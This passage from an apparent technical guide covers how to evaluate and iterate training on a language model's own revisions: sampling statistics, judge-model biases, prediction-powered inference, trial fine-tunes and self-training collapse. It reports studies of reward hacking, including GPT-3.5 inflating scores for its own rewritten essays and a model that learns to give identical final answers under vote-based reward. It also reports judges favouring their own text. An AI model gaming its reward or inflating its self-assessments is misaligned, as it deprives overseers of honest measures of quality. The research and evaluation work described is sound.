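A smaller gain takes far more pairs to detect. The table shows how many pairs give an 80 percent chance that the whole interval lies above zero, if *s* stays at 1.05.

| True mean gain | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 100 |
| 0.20 | about 220 |
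| 0.10 | about 870 |
| 0.05 | about 3,500 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. It takes about 350 pairs to show that a true gain of 0.30 is above 0.14, and not just above zero.

### Rare errors and risky prompts

If the judge finds no severe error in 200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no severe error about 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives a quick estimate of this upper bound.

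If an error occurs in 0.5 percent of revisions, a check of 200 pairs has a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of missing it. In a batch of 100,000, that error would appear in 500 training examples. Checking about 600 pairs reduces the chance of missing it to 5 percent. These figures hold when the batch is much larger than the sample.

A random sample also contains few prompts of any uncommon type. If 1 percent of prompts are about medicines, a sample of 200 pairs will include about two such prompts. The developer can instead divide the batch into types and draw a separate sample from each, taking extra pairs where a mistake would do the most harm. To estimate the average gain for the whole batch, the developer multiplies each type's average gain by that type's share of the batch and adds the results.

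Suppose all 150 failures in the invented batch are among the 200 medical questions, and the developer checks 100 medical pairs and 100 others. The expected averages are −1.25 and 0.69, so the weighted estimate is 0.2 × (−1.25) + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.30. Without the weights, the estimate would be −0.28, because half of the sample is medical. The interval for the whole batch is about 0.21 to 0.39, narrower than with a simple random sample of 200. The interval for the medical questions alone is −1.50 to −1.00, which shows that the revisions make those answers worse.

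### Counting phrases in the whole batch

Some faults are hard to notice one pair at a time. If 3 percent of revisions end with the same cheerful farewell, a judge will see it about six times in 200 pairs and may find it harmless each time. A program can search the whole batch, counting how often each five-word opening, last sentence, and run of five or six words appears, then list those that are much more common in the revisions than in the originals. In a batch of 10,000, it might find the farewell in 300 revisions and 5 originals.

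A count like this could have revealed the repeated emojis in Zhang's Llama data before training. It won't find a habit that is worded differently each time, such as moralising, so someone still has to read the revisions to catch it.

### Biases of judging models

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so a developer may want a model to judge most of the pairs. The model's preferences can then distort the result.

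One of these is a preference for the answer in a particular position, first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judging models on pairs shown in both orders. The share of verdicts for the first position differed from one half by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased.

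Newer models are less swayed by the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped, and subtracted how often it changes when the judge sees the same prompt again. By this measure, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models.

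The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test of chat answers. But on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. If a developer always showed the revision second, Haiku's verdicts would make the revisions look better than they were. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the problem but takes twice as many judgments.

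*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some judge models preferred padded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on ordinary answers. But when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five newer judges turned against it in a substantial share of cases.

Preference models differ in the same way. In tests on school maths in *One Bias After Another* (2026), one Llama-based preference model picked the correct answer 81 percent of the time when that answer was concise and 56 percent when it was wordy. An older model, DeBERTa, picked it 50 percent of the time when it was concise and 84 percent when it was wordy. A developer therefore can't assume whether a judge is biased towards short or long answers, and needs to compare its choices with human ones on pairs where the revision is much longer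 than the original.

Evidence about judges' preference for their own text is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Most other judges showed a much smaller effect, and some showed none. On another test, a majority vote of five models reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control described earlier, only 51 percent of the examples in previous studies remained statistically significant.

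In a check of self-revisions, the same model has usually written both answers, so a judge that prefers its own writing shouldn't favour either one. Labels can still bias a judge, though. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference disappeared when the researchers hid the source. A label such as "revised" might also influence a judge, so it is safer to leave it out.

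Simple agreement with people is a poor test of a judge. In the invented batch, a judge that always chose the revision would agree with a perfect judge on 80 percent of untied pairs without detecting a single failure. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that always chooses the revision, both are 0.80, so κ is 0. In Norman and colleagues' study, the best judge of chat answers agreed with people 85 percent of the time, but its κ was only 0.51.

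### Correcting a judge with a few human judgements

A biased judge can still be useful if the developer measures its bias on a random sample and subtracts it. This is the idea of *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). Suppose people judge *n* pairs, and a preference model estimates the gain for those pairs and for *N* others. If *Y* is the human judgement and *f* is the model's estimate, the corrected mean gain is

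(average of *f* over the *N* other pairs) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* human-judged pairs)

and its 95 percent interval has a margin of

1.96 · √(σ²_{f−Y} / *n* + σ²_f / *N*)

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its estimates. With many unlabelled pairs, the second term is small, so the margin depends mostly on how much the errors vary. A model that overrates every revision by the same amount does no harm, because the correction removes it completely.

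For example, a batch of 10,000 revisions might have the same proportions as the invented one. The preference model scores every pair correctly except for a third of the bad revisions, which it scores +1 instead of their true gain of −2 because they contain padding. People judge 200 of the pairs, and the model's average score over the other 9,800 is 0.45. The 200 include ten padded failures, each overrated by 3 points, so the model overrates the judged pairs by an average of 30 / 200 = 0.15. The corrected estimate of the average gain is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

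The interval is about 0.21 to 0.39, compared with 0.15 to 0.45 from the human judgements alone. Getting the narrower interval without the preference model would take about 500 human judgements.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data, including photographs of galaxies. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the help of an image classifier and 449 without it. When they treated the predictions as true instead of correcting them, the resulting interval did not contain the correct value in any application.

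An unreliable judge can make the corrected interval wider than the human-only one. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying *f* by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human judgements, and with λ at 1, it is the same as in the original method. When λ is chosen from the data, the interval is essentially never wider than in either case.

A more accurate judge helps more. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers in 68 percent of comparisons. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often in both directions, combining 200 human judgements with a judge like this gives at most the precision of about 230 human judgements alone. With 90 percent agreement, the limit would be about 550.

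The method also depends on how the developer collects the human judgements. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimates are biased if the chance of getting a label depends on what that label would have been. This could happen if people skipped the pairs they found hardest to judge. The paper also shows that the intervals are too narrow if the developer reuses the data that trained the predictor. The developer therefore needs new comparisons to correct a preference model, even if plenty of the ones it was trained on are available.

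### A small trial fine-tune

A spot check measures how good the revisions are as answers. It can't show how much of their advantage a student model will learn, or how much the training itself will reduce the quality of the student's answers. The developer can measure both by training on a small part of the batch first.

In a trial, one copy of the starting model trains on, say, 2,000 revisions. A control copy trains with the same settings on the original responses to the same prompts. Both copies and the unchanged starting model then answer new prompts, and judges compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

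The earlier formula for a student's net change, *t* · *g* − *h*, shows why the trial needs both comparisons. Suppose again that 70 percent of the revisions' advantage carries over to new prompts, that training itself lowers quality by 0.10, and that the starting model wrote the originals.

| Student trained on revisions, compared with | Batch with a mean gain of 0.30 | Batch with a mean gain of 0.10 |
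|---|---|---|
| Control trained on the originals | +0.21 | +0.07 |
| Untrained starting model | +0.11 | −0.03 |

In the right-hand column, the revisions are better training data than the originals, but the developer would do better not to train at all. Comparing the student only with the control would not show that skipping training is better.

These differences are smaller than the mean gain, so they take more test prompts to detect. If the differences between answers vary as much as the gains in the batch, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 takes about 200 prompts, and the same chance of detecting 0.11 takes about 720. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by their overall averages, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging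 each model's repeated answers to the same question as well lets evaluators detect differences several times smaller. Neither technique removes the need for repeated training runs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further safeguards that would suit a trial like this. One is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference. Another is a positive control, which checks that the test can detect a known change. For example, a developer could add needless warnings to a tenth of the control's answers and see whether the judges' scores fall.

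The trial should measure more than the quality that the revisions were meant to improve:

- helpfulness, if the revisions aim at harmlessness, including later turns of a conversation, where Zhang's model lost the most
- refusals of harmless requests
- the length of answers and the frequency of repeated phrases
- abilities that the batch doesn't cover, such as mathematics or code
- results for each type of prompt, at the temperature that users will get

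A small test can miss a large loss on these measures, so failing to detect a loss isn't enough. The developer should decide in advance how big a loss is acceptable. If the limit is 2 points on a maths test and the interval for the change runs from −3 to +1, the student hasn't passed. The interval includes zero, but it also includes losses of more than 2 points.

A habit that is barely visible after 2,000 examples may become stronger over 100,000. The developer can save copies of the model during the full training run, repeat the tests on each copy, and stop if one does worse than the one before it.

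## What happens when a model trains on its own revisions again and again?

After one round of training, a developer can have the model write and revise new answers, train it on the revisions, and repeat the process. Over many rounds, the model may keep improving, level off or get worse.

The earlier formula for accuracy after revision can produce all three outcomes. The reviser in that example breaks even at 75 percent accuracy, so a weaker model would gain less each round and level off near 75 percent, while a stronger one would fall towards it. This assumes that each student learns the full benefit of the revisions and that the reviser keeps right answers and repairs wrong ones at constant rates. The gains can continue only if the model gets better at revising as well as answering, or if the reviser gets new information from outside. In practice the repair rate may well fall, because the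 mistakes that survive several rounds are likely to be ones the model can't recognise.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models can gain from their own judgement. Each model answered a question many times, judged its answers, and trained on those it accepted. This method filters first answers and doesn't rewrite them, but like self-revision it works only if the model can tell a better answer from a worse one. The researchers define the generation-verification gap as

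(average quality of the answers after selection by the model's own judgement) − (average quality of all its answers)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the gap between the accepted answers and all its answers is about 17 points. A student that copied the accepted answers perfectly would improve by this gap, just as one that copied revisions perfectly would improve by their mean gain.

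In repeated training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. The two smallest models improved by more than the gap in the first round, but only because fine-tuning had also taught them the required answer format.

The 7-billion-parameter model also lost variety. With each round it became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't recognise right answers it rarely gave, so training removed them.

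A made-up example with two questions shows how this can happen. On question A, the model is right 60 percent of the time, and it accepts 80 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. On question B, it is right 10 percent of the time, and it accepts 50 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. Each student copies the accepted answers perfectly.

| Rounds | Right on A | Right on B | Average | Solved at least once in 20 attempts, average | Gain from one more round |
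|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 94% | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 71% | 6% | 39% | 87% | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 79% | 4% | 42% | 79% | 2.6 points |
| 3 | 86% | 3% | 44% | 71% | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% | 51% | 0.1 points |

Average accuracy rises in every round, but the model ends up always right on A and always wrong on B. By then it gives only one answer to each question, so its judgement has no alternatives to choose between.

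Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling-off with a pair of equations. They measure a model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, *U*ₛ, and about the answers it selects as best, *U*ᵥ. Both fall at a speed that depends on the gap between them:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*, d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*

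Here *E* grows with the gap *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, and α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones. If *E* increases linearly with the gap, the gap approaches its final value exponentially. For one model with a billion parameters, the fitted rate was 0.244 per cycle, so each cycle closes about 22 percent of the remaining distance, and about 9 percent is left after ten cycles. A developer could in principle fit this curve to the first few cycles and predict where the gains will end.

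The curves fitted ten cycles of training well, but they treat lower uncertainty as improvement, so a model that became more confident in its wrong answers would also count as improving. Accuracy did rise in the experiments, for example from 30.3 to 45.1 percent for Phi-4-mini on competition mathematics, though the researchers measured this on the training problems. Adding a limited number of answers from a stronger model changed the final accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.4 points on average, and it made little difference whether those answers came early or late.

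### Tasks where the model can't check itself

Some tasks have no gap even in the first round. On factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 41 percent of the time, and selecting answers by its own judgement changed this by less than 0.3 points. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check in theory, but only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested benefited from checking their own solutions. The same Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and selection raised this by 17 points.

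In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open-weight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, so a gap opened between the two abilities, then usually closed with further training. Self-checking might therefore help with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall.

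When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Such a model could accept an outdated answer when checking its own revisions. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged recall much more than recognition. The researchers didn't test repeated self-training, but each round of training on revisions is also further training on other material and could have the same effect.

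### Less noise, but less signal

Even a model that never judges its own answers can improve for a few rounds and then get worse. Wu and colleagues prove this for the linear regression described earlier, where repeated training reduces random error but adds systematic error.

Each new model trains on its teacher's predictions for a fresh set of inputs, which reveal only part of the teacher's weights, and it loses the rest. Random errors point in all directions, so each round removes a large share of them. A strong pattern shows up in almost any set of inputs, so each round removes only a little of it. The expected error after *t* rounds is the sum of a systematic part *B*ₜ and a random part *V*ₜ:

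*B*ₜ = *r*²*s*(1 − (*s*/(*s* + τ))^(*t*+1))²

*V*ₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τ*r*²*s*^(2*t*+1)/(*s* + τ)^(2*t*+2)

The true pattern has strength *r*² and lies along a direction in which the inputs vary *s* times as much as in any other. There are 1 + τ parameters for every example. In the example used earlier, *s* is 25, and τ, *r*² and the initial noise are all 1. The formulas then give these errors:

| Rounds | Random error | Systematic error | Total |
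|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

The total error falls for the first two rounds and then rises. After five rounds the model is worse than it was at the start. With enough rounds the error approaches 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. A stronger pattern lasts through more rounds. If *s* is 100, the error is lowest after three rounds, at 0.29.

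The researchers saw a similar U shape when they repeatedly trained an image classifier on its own labels, starting from moderately noisy ones. The improvement lasted longer when the starting labels were noisier.

In the linear model, each student copies its teacher's predictions, with no revision step to improve the training answers and no filter to remove bad ones. The copied predictions also lack the fresh noise that every sampled revision contains. A language model may therefore reach its best point earlier or later than the formulas predict. Wu and colleagues list filtered labels, reused data and non-linear models as open problems.

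### Model collapse

According to Yi and colleagues, Shumailov and others showed in 2024 that model collapse can develop when models train repeatedly on unfiltered output. The models shift away from the original data, and some kinds of output disappear. Gerstgrasser and others responded the same year, reporting that the error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add each new synthetic batch to it.

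A simple case shows why keeping the data matters. Suppose a model only has to learn the average of some numbers. Its first estimate comes from a real sample and has an expected squared error of 1. The model then generates a new sample of the same size, scattered around that estimate.

If each model trains only on the newest sample, that sample's random error adds 1 to the expected squared error, which reaches 10 after ten models and keeps growing. If each model instead trains on the newest sample and all the earlier data, the second sample makes up half of the data, the third makes up a third, and so on. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is 1.55 after ten models and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

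The error never falls below 1 in either case. Keeping real data limits the damage from copying, but it doesn't make the model better than training on the real data alone.

These results apply to copying, where nothing improves the answers before the next model trains on them. Revision can improve the answers in each round, and a filter can add information from outside the model. Unfiltered copying has a mean advantage *g* of zero, so the earlier formula *t* · *g* − *h* reduces to −*h*, the harm from training.

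Over 40 rounds, Yi and colleagues' digit generator improved with a good filter but lost quality and variety without one.

Training on filtered revisions can still go wrong over many rounds. If *g* shrinks while *h* stays the same, a process that improved the model at first will eventually make it worse. A biased filter also shifts the model towards the same bias, and if teacher and student share a base model, the teacher could pass hidden traits to the student again in each round.

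### When the author is also the critic

When a model scores its own revisions, the scores can rise while quality falls, so a developer who relies on them may miss the decline. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author, scoring each essay, suggesting changes and rewriting it, and repeated this five times. Human readers scored the same essays using the same written criteria, and no reader saw two versions of one essay.

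The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell after the last rewrite. The human scores improved steadily, as the judge's did, only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one rewrite or later declined.

The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the inflation. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the history, gave scores close to the human ones. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant, although a test with 23 essays could have missed a moderate gap. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and humans rated its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

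This experiment involved no training. If a developer trained on the rewrites that such a judge scored highest, the next model would learn whatever the judge overrates, then write and judge the next batch. Scoring with a fresh copy of the model is an easy precaution, but the copy has the same misinformation, so it could still miss an error like GPT-4's mistranslation about the diabetic mice.

### Training on the model's own votes

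In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model using its own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each maths problem 32 times. The researchers counted the most common final answer as correct, whether or not it was, and used reinforcement learning to make attempts with that answer more likely. They then used the updated model's most common answers to grade its attempts at the next problems.

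On two of three training sets, the model's best test scores were about twice its original score and matched those from training with real answer keys. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model then wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns a perfect training score because identical answers always agree with each other.

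Other studies report similar failures:

- *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most probable answer eventually drives that answer's probability to 1, even if it is wrong.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example in which a model works through a problem correctly but then writes "0" as its final answer, to agree with its other attempts.
- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under long training on votes. When the reward was the model's confidence, that model collapsed too, after about 200 steps.

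Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse. The first was to test the model on 1 percent of the problems, for which they had real answers, and use the results to decide when to stop training. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which kept performance up for three passes through the data. The third was to collect all the votes from the original model before training began, which gave about the same peak performance without the instability. This last result is a reason for developers to try training on one large batch of revisions from the starting model before running several rounds.

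Researchers still don't agree on when training without answer keys works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper from October, calls the question unsettled.

### Updating the teacher with an answer key

Repeated updating has worked much better when verified solutions guide it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy self-distillation with a teacher that had the verified solution in its input. Earlier versions of the method kept this teacher frozen, but the researchers replaced it with the newly trained student after every small batch of problems, for up to 200 batches.

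A frozen teacher gave little guidance on recovering from mistakes. After a student's wrong answer, it assigned a 94.5 percent probability to ending the response. Where a student had begun to reconsider with a word such as "wait", the teacher assigned that word a probability of only 22 percent. An updated teacher became much more likely to support such corrections.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, with the models' built-in mode for long reasoning switched off except in the last row.

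| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.5% | 17.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| Updated teacher | 65.8% | 60.0% |
| Updated teacher and short rewrites | 66.0% | 61.9% |
| Untrained, long reasoning switched on | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Updating the teacher clearly helped, but the last row shows that the untrained models could already score about as well when they reasoned at length. The trained models wrote answers of similar length, so most of the gain may come from using an existing ability in a mode where it had been switched off. Gemma-4-12B gives better evidence of a new gain, because its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 63.6 percent while its answers stayed the same length. These scores also appear to be each method's best during training, which would make them slightly too high.

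The short rewrites in the table are self-revisions. The model rewrote its own solution more directly, without seeing the verified one, and the researchers used a rewrite for SFT only if it was shorter than the original and reached the right answer. When they trained on these rewrites alone, without the teacher, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 19.5 to 2.4 percent, and its average answer shrank from 3,922 to 1,116 tokens.

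Every rewrite in that failed run had a final answer that matched the answer key. A likely explanation is that each update made the model's solutions shorter, and the next rewrites had to be shorter still, until too little reasoning remained. Checking answers could keep wrong ones out of the training data, but it couldn't prevent a systematic change in an unchecked property such as length.

Updating the source of the training signal made Shafayat and colleagues' model unstable but improved Yin and colleagues' models. The most obvious difference is that Shafayat and colleagues used only the model's own votes, while Yin and colleagues' updated teacher always had a verified solution. Self-Distillation Zero, which improved with a single teacher update, also relied on an answer key.

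### When to stop

Before running another round, the developer can compare a sample of the current model's revisions with its first answers, without knowing which is which. If the revisions are no better, training on them is unlikely to help. The mean gain from the first round is out of date because the model's first answers have changed.

Other warning signs appear during training:

- **The model's own scores rise while outside scores don't.** In Shafayat and colleagues' collapse, agreement between answers jumped just as test accuracy fell.
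- **The model suddenly moves away from the starting model.** The KL divergence between the two rose sharply at the same moment.
- **Fewer problems are solved at least once in many attempts.** Average accuracy can still be rising when this begins, as in the two-question example.
- **Different prompts get the same answer, or answers keep getting shorter or longer.** A program can track both.
- **The model can confirm facts but no longer produce them.** A test that only asks whether a statement is true could miss this loss.

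The outside test needs answers or judgements that never enter training. A small test is enough to catch a collapse, where the model stops solving problems. One percent of DAPO is about 174 problems. With one attempt at each, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is too wide to detect a loss of 2 points.

Small losses can also add up without any round looking bad. A model that loses half a point per round is 3 points worse after six rounds, even though each drop may look like chance. The developer should therefore compare every new model with both the starting model and the best one so far, and keep the best one in case later rounds don't beat it.
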